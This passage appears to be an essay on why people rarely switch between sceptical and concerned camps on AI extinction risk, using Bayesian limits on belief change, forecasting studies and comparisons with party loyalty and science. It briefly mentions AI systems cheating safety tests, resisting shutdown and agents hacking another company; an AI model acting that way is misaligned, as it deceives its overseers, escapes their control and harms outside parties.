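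People don't always have reason to adopt the fear they expect to feel later. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on board. That gives her no reason to raise her estimate before she leaves home. He generally trusts his future self about AI, because that person will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call. The alarm that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4 may therefore have been partly a late correction and partly an overreaction.

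People can also expect to grow more worried for a while without breaking the rule. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after the first mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so you put your risk of death at 8%. You should expect, with 80% confidence, to see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%. There is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and lower it to zero.

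People who think powerful AI is likely but not certain to arrive, and that its dangers are small, should raise their p(doom) as it gets closer, but not by much. The median sceptic was already 90% sure that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, so becoming certain of it would justify raising their p(doom) only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

Yoshua Bengio could reasonably change his view much more in 2023, because he had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. A sceptic who shared the study group's expectations would need a reason beyond an impressive model release to jump to 20%.

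### A limit on conversions

The same rule about averages limits how often a coherent person can expect to convert. Suppose her p(doom) is now p, and there is a chance r that it will ever reach some higher level, q. Imagine that she stops updating if it gets there. Her average final figure is then at least r × q, since her figure can't be below zero in the other cases. That average has to equal p, so

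r ≤ p ÷ q.

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved a general version of this in 1939. It holds however many times she updates. A sceptic at 0.12% should therefore see at most a 0.6% chance (0.12 ÷ 20) of ever reaching 20%.

When p(doom) falls, the limit applies to the chance that no catastrophe happens. Someone whose p(doom) falls from 20% to 1% has raised that chance from 80% to 99%, so the limit is 80 ÷ 99, or about 81%.

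| p(doom) now | p(doom) later | Highest coherent chance of ever getting there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1% | 12% |
| 0.12% | 5% | 2.4% |
| 0.12% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 5% | 84% |
| 20% | 1% | 81% |
| 99% | 5% | 1.1% |

Given their own probability estimates, typical sceptics should almost never convert, while typical concerned people could do so often. The difference comes from how close each estimate is to 0% or 100%, not from which camp is more open-minded. A pessimist as certain as Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, should expect to convert about as rarely as the sceptics do.

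Rosenberg and colleagues noticed this limit in their own data. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% could not consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%, so the study was bound to find small expected changes in that group. Even over a lifetime, a group of eleven people at 0.12% should produce, on average, about a quarter of one convert to 5%. The fact that none of the sceptics converted in eight weeks is therefore no reason to fault them.

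The limit is tightest for people with extremely low estimates. Carlsmith uses the example of David Thorstad, a philosopher who once estimated the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should put the chance that she will ever reach 1% at less than one in 50,000. If she also thinks that very impressive AI is more likely than not, and suspects that it would make her "at least 1%" worried, her estimates are inconsistent. Thorstad later called even his own number too generous, and he doubts that estimating AI risk in this way makes sense.

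For the concerned group, 81% is only an upper limit on the chance of converting. A person at 20% could approach that limit only if she were going to receive nearly conclusive evidence that AI is safe. If she learned nothing useful before 2100, her chance of converting would be zero. So to judge whether the concerned participants moved too little, we also need to know how quickly evidence arrives.

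### How much movement to expect

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that a coherent person's expected movement in belief over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability, p. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when she is certain. People who keep changing their minds without becoming any surer are therefore probably overreacting.

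Their simplest example is two tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

| Tosses | Chance of two heads at the start, after one toss and after two | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

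The four outcomes are equally likely, and their average movement is 0.1875, exactly the uncertainty at the start.

The median concerned participant also started at 25%, so she too should expect total movement of 0.1875 by the time she learns the answer. If she learns it in 2100, she has about 500 eight-week periods to wait. Spread evenly, the movement is 0.000375 per period. The square root of that is about 0.02, so a typical change over eight weeks would be about two percentage points.

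The concerned participants changed more than this. Leaving out the person who fell from 60% to 30%, the typical change among the other ten, calculated the same way, was about four points. The comparison is crude, since evidence doesn't arrive evenly and the spring of 2023 was unusually eventful, but it doesn't support the idea that these people were refusing to move. Two points every eight weeks is also far too slow to make many conversions likely during the study.

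Moving too much may be a more common fault than moving too little. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than they should have, given how much uncertainty disappeared. The same people tended to move too much throughout the year, so this was partly a personal habit. But their questions had answers within a few years at most, and someone who changes an election forecast too much may still not change their view on extinction.

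In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If people treat AI the same way, they will adjust their p(doom) too much after ordinary news and too little after the rare event that should make them change sides. Frequent small updates would therefore not show that a person would respond properly to strong evidence.

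None of this limits how much people can revise their timelines. A big swing in a probability is informative because a probability has to stay between 0% and 100%, but a date has no such bounds. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of average forecasts, however erratic, could come from a coherent person who is uncertain enough about the answer. So the fact that Daniel Kokotajlo has moved his date both earlier and later is not, by itself, evidence of poor reasoning.

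### Where the benchmark can fail

All these limits start from the person's own figure, and the figure may be wrong. Suppose that 5% of a large group of sceptics at 0.12% eventually reached 20%, and that 20% was then a reasonable view. Turning the limit around, their average estimate should have been at least

5% × 20% = 1%,

more than eight times what they said. Augenblick and Rabin make the related point that a person who updates perfectly from a bad starting figure will drift, on average, toward the right one. A steady flow of conversions in one direction would therefore suggest that the group it came from had started in the wrong place.

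One wave of conversions is weaker evidence than a steady flow. Sceptics all see the same events, so a single surprise could convert many of them at once, even if each had been right to think that surprise very unlikely. The limit applies to the average over all the ways events might have gone, and we see only one of them.

People who discover that their old estimate was bad shouldn't defend it. Carlsmith notes that, by the rule, he should have seen less than a 50% chance of ever doubling his 5%, and he doubts that the evidence he received between his two estimates was strong enough to justify the increase. He concludes that he was simply wrong, and that it is better to say "oops" than to stay consistent with a mistake.

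Bayes' rule also assumes that a person has already thought through every argument. But people encounter new arguments, as some of the Harvard audience probably did, and these can properly change their minds without any new fact about the world. Carlsmith makes fun of applying the rule too strictly by imagining an interviewer who demands the probability that the next president will be a potato. The interviewee says one in 10^50, thinks again and says one in 10^40, and the interviewer accuses her of an absurdly unlikely change of mind. Her first answer was never a considered estimate, and many people's first p(doom) is probably closer to that kind of answer than to a forecast.

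Some people would do better to give a range than a single probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not chance. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six but could be as high as four in six. If a sceptic's range is 0.1% to 5%, the highest chance she can coherently give to her estimate later reaching 20% is anywhere from 0.5% to 25%, which is too wide a range for the limit to be very useful.

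People who follow the same rule may also disagree about what counts as evidence. Suppose a new AI passes every safety test. One person at 20% thinks that 90% of safe systems would pass, but only 10% of dangerous ones. The result divides her odds by nine, so she falls to 2.7%, which puts her near the other camp. Another person at 20% thinks dangerous systems would cheat well enough to pass 90% of the time too, so he stays at 20%.

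But if dangerous and safe systems are equally likely to pass, they are also equally likely to fail, so a failure shouldn't worry him either. Carlsmith recalls hearing a worried person say in 2018 that he would accept experimental evidence as a reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. This breaks the rule that anyone who would be more worried by a bad result must be at least slightly reassured by a good one.

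According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. Rosenberg and colleagues add that the groups might picture different events when they hear the same question. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a concerned person may imagine one that defies powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine one that meets the definition only on a technicality.

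Continued disagreement between sceptics and concerned people doesn't prove that either side is irrational. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed that two rational people must end up with the same estimate if they start from the same probabilities, know each other's current estimates, and know that they know them. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice. Sceptics and concerned people plainly start from different ones.

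Those starting figures may have come from friends as much as from evidence, and even people who update well will correct for that slowly. If a sceptic and a concerned person agree on the strength of each new piece of evidence, they multiply their odds by the same number each time, so the concerned person's odds stay 208 times as high as the sceptic's. Their percentages become close only when the evidence is strong enough to make both of them nearly certain.

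## What the rates say about social lock-in

Social lock-in is a simpler explanation of why so few people convert. Friends, an employer, an audience or a sense of identity may keep someone in a camp that the evidence would otherwise have persuaded them to leave. This is plausible because the camps overlap closely with social circles. In the eight-week study, nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and most of the concerned participants came through the effective altruism community.

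The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Few people change camps.
2. The evidence has been strong enough to move more of them.
3. Starting beliefs do not explain the shortfall.
4. Therefore, social ties hold people in place.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is probably true, but nobody has measured it well. None of the 22 people in the eight-week study converted, and 22 people are too few to estimate a yearly rate precisely.

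The second premise is doubtful, at least for sceptics. To move someone from 0.12% to even 5%, the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 44. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would react to various events. If AIs killed large numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the second deadlier than the first, the median sceptic would still put the chance of existential catastrophe at only 1.3%. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents hacked another company, so by the sceptics' own standards, the incidents of 2026 were nowhere near enough to make them change sides.

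Concerned people need less evidence to change sides, since dividing the odds by just under five would take someone from 20% to 5%. The median concerned participant said that a theoretical solution to alignment, accepted by most people who had thought about it carefully, would lower their estimate to 2%, but nobody has produced one. Models began to do much better on Anthropic's alignment tests in 2025, which was some reassuring evidence, but the following summer's incidents were evidence for concern. Someone who responded properly to both could easily have ended up with the same estimate as before.

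A defender of the argument could say that sceptics may have come to demand far too much evidence because they mostly talk to one another. That is possible, but the lock-in would then affect how they interpret events, and we can't tell from a low rate of conversion whether their interpretation is wrong.

The third premise also fails for typical sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% can coherently see at most a 2.4% chance of ever raising that estimate to 5%, so sceptics' starting beliefs are enough to explain why they rarely convert. The two groups also start from different views of history, and a year of AI news has little bearing on either. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as the large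 mammals of most continents did after humans arrived.

Starting estimates don't explain everything, though. At the Harvard talk, newcomers changed their estimates a lot and self-described experts mostly didn't, even though Kestin and Soares found that both groups had started with similar ones. The experts may have been concerned about their friendships and reputations, or they may have heard the arguments before. There were only ten experts, too few to support a firm conclusion.

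Another difficulty with the third premise is that people may get their starting beliefs from their friends without necessarily being locked in. Lock-in is about what stops people from leaving a camp, whatever brought them in. A student could become a pessimist because her roommates are pessimists and still leave as soon as the evidence changes. Another could become one by reading alone, then find a job and a spouse in the movement and never leave.

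Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. People may keep their views because they aren't paying attention, or because they hate admitting a mistake even to themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues mention explicit arguments, worldviews that are hard to put into words, and motivated thinking as possible influences on their participants' beliefs, and leave open how much each matters.

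### Salary, friendship and identity

If social ties keep people from changing sides, a salary is the most obvious one. Hinton said when he left Google that people who work for an organisation censor themselves, and Jacob Coxon reported that many colleagues who stayed in their jobs agreed with him about the danger. Both accounts suggest that a job affects what people say and do, but not that it changes what they believe, since Hinton became alarmed while he was still employed at Google.

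Some people's behavior doesn't fit the salary explanation. Evan Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic after saying in public that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Adrià Garriga-Alonso gave up a job in AI safety because he no longer believed that much of the work was needed. So a salary doesn't always keep people quiet or in place, but we can't tell from these cases how often it does, because people who stay for the money are unlikely to say so publicly.

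The best testimony about the influence of friends comes from the member of the AI safety community who found Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reassuring but kept a high p(doom) afterward, partly for fear of losing status among friends. The fear delayed the change of belief as well as its announcement, so this was lock-in in the full sense. But the delay lasted months rather than years, and the loss of status mostly didn't happen.

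Social pressure can also drive people out, as David Shapiro says happened to him. A group that punishes dissent may keep its timid members but lose its stubborn ones, so the pressure could raise or lower the overall rate.

Yoshua Bengio is the main source for the claim that identity keeps people from facing AI risk. He has admitted that he looked away from the risks of his own research for years, and he thinks AI companies now have the same problem. He told Goldman that competition pushes them toward a self-image in which their work is inherently good, and that people keep thoughts from arising "if they threaten who we think we are". Beyond his own case, he can only infer this. He also says that many leaders of the big AI companies share his concerns and believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good. Those leaders evidently did recognize the risks, so identity could at most have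 kept them from reconsidering their decision to carry on.

Political psychologists have tested on a larger scale whether strong commitments make people ignore evidence. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, brought together researchers who had published rival theories about which people have the most rigid beliefs. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity, and the only one they could all agree on was how far people move toward new evidence. They then ran two studies with 6,181 Americans, using political claims such as that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents.

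People with more extreme politics generally changed their views less, but the effect was very small. The difference between conservatives and liberals was also very small, about a twentieth of a standard deviation. If you picked one of each at random, the conservative would be more rigid about 51% of the time. Bowes and colleagues conclude that broad claims of a strong link between ideology and rigidity are probably unwarranted.

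That is some evidence that strong commitments alone don't stop people from changing their minds. But nobody in these studies risked a job or a friendship by changing a survey answer, so people who have built a career on their view of AI might behave differently.

### When peers change their minds

The most direct evidence about deference comes from the eight-week study. Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more, up from about 0.4%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say their p(doom) had halved.

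| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| **Superforecasters reach 5%** | | |
| Chance of this by 2030 | 5% | 30% |
| P(doom) if it happens | 1% | 28% |
| P(doom) if it doesn't | 0.02% | 16.7% |
| Value, compared with an oracle | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| **Alignment researchers halve their estimates** | | |
| Chance of this by 2030 | 3% | 20% |
| P(doom) if it happens | 0.1% | 6% |
| P(doom) if it doesn't | 0.1% | 32.4% |
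| Value, compared with an oracle | 0% | 2.43% |

Every figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a column aren't exactly consistent with each other. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would score 100%, so even the best of these questions is worth little to a typical participant.

Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel pressure to go along with their social or intellectual peers. Or they may treat their peers' views as evidence, because if people whose reasoning they trust have changed their minds by 2030, something surprising has probably come to light. The researchers think the second explanation is more likely, but their study can't distinguish between the two.

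The sceptics' numbers fit the information reading fairly well. Something dramatic would probably have to happen for the median superforecaster to go from 0.4% to 5%, and a sceptic who didn't know what it was should still be more worried. The median sceptic would rise only to 1%, whereas someone who just wanted to fit in would presumably move closer to their peers' 5%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also conclude that each group trusts authorities like themselves much more than the other side's. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because sceptics already think the alignment researchers' estimates are far too high and would learn little about the danger if those estimates halved. A change of mind is more informative when it comes from someone who shared your view. A fairer test would be to ask sceptics how they would react if alignment researchers became more worried.

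Deference could also keep a camp's members from changing their estimates, even without social pressure. Suppose that 100 forecasters have each seen evidence that would justify an estimate of 5%, but each waits for ten respected colleagues to change their estimates first. Nobody does, and everyone takes the others' silence as a sign that the evidence is weak. If ten of them did change, the other 90 would follow almost at once. Treating colleagues as a source of information is usually sensible, but here it leads the group to ignore evidence that every member has seen.

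The answer to the concerned group's question will probably be no. Christiano's public estimates of near-term risk rose in 2026, and Soares was still arguing in March that superintelligence would kill everyone. If neither changes his view by 2030, a yes would require all three of the others to halve their estimates.

### What people gain and lose by leaving

Most public accounts of leaving a movement come from people who left the safety side. Shapiro broke with it altogether, and Garriga-Alonso left his safety job while still worrying about other catastrophes. Hinton and Bengio left the optimist camp, but they came from universities and company laboratories, so their cases provide little evidence about how hard it is to leave e/acc. Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc, has made a concession in debate but remained an accelerationist.

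No known count exists of departures from either movement. The visible cases would be a poor substitute, because the two movements record departures differently. People in AI safety often write long posts about how their views have changed. The other movement is online and has many pseudonymous members, so someone who tires of it can stop posting without explanation.

Converting has rewards as well as drawbacks. Coxon's resignation post reached far more people than a post by an engineer who had decided to stay would have. Shapiro thinks fame keeps prominent pessimists where they are, but fame can also reward someone for leaving.

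The rewards of publicly changing sides go mainly to prominent people and to the first few who do it. A hundredth resignation from an AI company would get little news coverage. The losses affect more people and last longer, since an unknown engineer who leaves has to find new work and perhaps new friends. Hinton was 75 and ready to retire, so he had less to lose by leaving than most of his colleagues. An ordinary member of either camp would probably lose more than they gained by converting publicly.

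The rewards and penalties for changing sides depend more on announcing the change than on the change in belief. Some people keep their conversion private to avoid the penalties, which makes conversions look rarer than they are. Press attention can make them look more common by presenting someone who had long been worried as a new convert. Neither effect is easy to measure, so the number of public conversions is a poor guide to the number of real ones.

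### Why a rate can't settle the question

Suppose a survey finds that 4% of optimists become pessimists in a year. Every optimist might have a 4% chance of converting, or 90% might never convert while the other 10% each have a 40% chance per year. Both possibilities produce the same figure in the first year, since 10% × 40% = 4%. Statisticians call the second one a mover–stayer model.

They diverge later. The table follows 1,000 optimists and assumes that nobody who converts goes back.

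| Year | New converts if everyone is equally movable | New converts if 900 never move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 38 | 24 |
| 3 | 37 | 14 |
| 5 | 34 | 5 |
| 10 | 28 | 0 |
| Total over ten years | 335 | 99 |

A falling rate isn't proof of a mover–stayer pattern, because there might just have been less news. A better test is whether people who have switched once switch again, which requires interviewing the same people repeatedly. If people can also switch back at the same rates, someone who converted last year has a 4% chance of switching again this year under the first model and a 40% chance under the second.

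Finding 900 people who never move wouldn't prove lock-in either, because the model separates movers from stayers but doesn't show why the stayers stay. Some might be afraid of losing their friends, while others might have a p(doom) of one in a million and no good reason to change it.

Mistakes in the data cause another problem. Suppose that nobody changes camp, but each survey puts a random 5% of people in the wrong one, because they misread the question or answer carelessly. Someone appears to switch if exactly one of their two answers is wrong, which happens

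0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

of the time. If 4% of people really do switch, the survey will show about 12.7%, and more than two thirds of the apparent switchers will be errors. A third interview helps, because 95% of the people whom an error moved out of their true camp will be back in it next time.

Real errors wouldn't be spread so evenly. Someone near 4% or 5% could cross the border by rounding differently, while someone at 0.001% or 90% almost never would. Such errors make people look more changeable than they are, so they could hide lock-in as well as create false converts.

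Famous converts are a selected sample, known partly because they converted, so their number doesn't show how often people change sides. Ten converts could come from a group of 50, which would mean that people change their minds often, or from a group of 50,000, which would mean that they hardly ever do.

### Rates in politics and science

Party loyalty is a useful comparison because political scientists have interviewed the same voters many times. Green and Platzman (2022), in *Partisan Stability During Turbulent Times*, used three American panels together spanning 2011 to 2020. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. About half gave the same answer every time. Over six to eight years, depending on the panel, only 8.5% to 12.5% drifted by a point or more, which can mean only a move from weak to strong Democrat.

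On average, people's answers in one interview accounted for about 89% of the variation in their answers in the next. That figure rose to about 95% after Green and Platzman corrected for errors in the answers, so more than half of the unexplained variation had come from those errors rather than from real change.

Both parties changed a good deal in those years, especially the Republicans under Donald Trump, but most voters did not switch parties. Lock-in could explain this, but so could most voters liking the changes or paying little attention to them. Green and Platzman add that meaningful change is common over a voter's lifetime, though rare within one presidential term.

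The American public's opinions about AI are much less settled than its party loyalties. In one of the panels, the correlation between people's answers about their party seven years apart was 0.86. In the Annenberg survey, the correlation between answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64 after only four months. Part of the difference is probably noise, since people know their party better than their opinion of AI. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that the general public's views on AI are locked in. Committed optimists and pessimists may be more like partisans.

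Other researchers have found mover–stayer patterns in politics. In *The Dynamics of Party Identification Reconsidered*, Clarke and McCutcheon (2009) compared several models on panels from the United States, Britain and Canada, and a version of the mover–stayer model did best. They describe party loyalty as substantially changeable. Their apparent disagreement with Green and Platzman is partly about which group to emphasize, since a population can contain many people who never move and a minority who move often. *The Dynamics of Party Support for New Labour* similarly divides English voters into Labour supporters who never waver and others whose support comes and goes.

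Neundorf, Stegmueller and Scotto, in *The individual-level dynamics of bounded partisanship*, followed West Germans over 24 years and again found groups with different degrees of stability. They also found that people who leave a party do not necessarily join its rival. Likewise, in the AI debate, Sarah Constantin gave up her main argument against doom without becoming a pessimist, so a count of people who cross from one camp to the other would miss her.

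Party loyalty is an imperfect comparison, because a party is something people belong to, while p(doom) is an estimate that can be right or wrong. Scientific beliefs are closer because they can also be right or wrong. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die, not because they are persuaded. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this claim by studying how research fields changed after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active.

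After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, and scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, compared with similar fields whose stars survived. The newcomers' papers tended to draw on different earlier work, and the increase was largest among the most highly cited papers. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the star, not because the star controlled grants or journals. In some close-knit fields, the star's collaborators may have continued to limit entry.

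This is good evidence that prominent people can shape what a field works on, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the new work came from different people. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little support for the belief that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. They also warn against applying their results to fields organized differently from the life sciences.

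The study suggests another reason a camp's opinions might stay the same. Staff at a safety organisation may rarely become optimists because optimists don't apply to work there, and an AI company may have few pessimists for a similar reason. Each place would then look uniform and stable even if everyone in it was open to persuasion.

Scientists who work with their opponents seldom convert either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in such projects whether they or their adversary had shifted their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, though many came to a more nuanced view. Similarly, 15 of the 22 participants in the eight-week study on AI revised their estimates, and none changed sides. The AI dispute therefore doesn't seem unusually rigid, although social ties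 may also keep scientists in other fields from changing sides.

### What would count as evidence of lock-in

The most useful study would compare people who have the same p(doom) but different social ties. For example, it could compare pessimists at 8% who work and socialize almost entirely within the safety movement with pessimists at 8% who have outside jobs and few friends in the movement. If starting beliefs explain the low rate of conversion, the two groups should convert about equally often when they see the same evidence, but if lock-in explains it, the first group should convert less. Researchers would have to check that the groups also agree on how to interpret the evidence, since two people can reach 8% for very different reasons.

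A gap between people's private and public views would be another sign of lock-in. Researchers could ask for people's p(doom) anonymously and compare it with what the same people say under their own names. Coxon's account of his former colleagues suggests such a gap existed inside the AI companies. A gap would show people feel pressure about what they say, which is only part of lock-in. If Bengio is right that people can keep unwelcome thoughts from arising, the most locked-in people would give the same answer in private as in public.

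Changes of mind that follow a new job would also suggest social lock-in, though new colleagues may have supplied new information. Garriga-Alonso changed his mind before he quit, so his case doesn't show that his job had been holding him back. The best evidence would come from people who lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, much as Azoulay and colleagues used deaths that had nothing to do with the state of a field.

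Suppose (the figures are invented) that a donor goes bankrupt and several safety organisations close. Over the next two years, 8% of their former staff become optimists, compared with 3% of staff at similar organisations that survived. The five-point difference would be a rough estimate of the share of staff who had stayed pessimists because of their jobs. It would be less convincing if most of the converts had gone to work for AI companies, because their new jobs might have tied them to the optimists.

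Cases in which friends switch together are the hardest to interpret. The friends may have read the same report, or one may have persuaded the other with a good argument. Lock-in is a more likely explanation if people switch only after a friend has announced a change, can give no new reason for switching, and say they had doubts for a long time. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to have recorded people's friendships and asked about their doubts before anyone switched.
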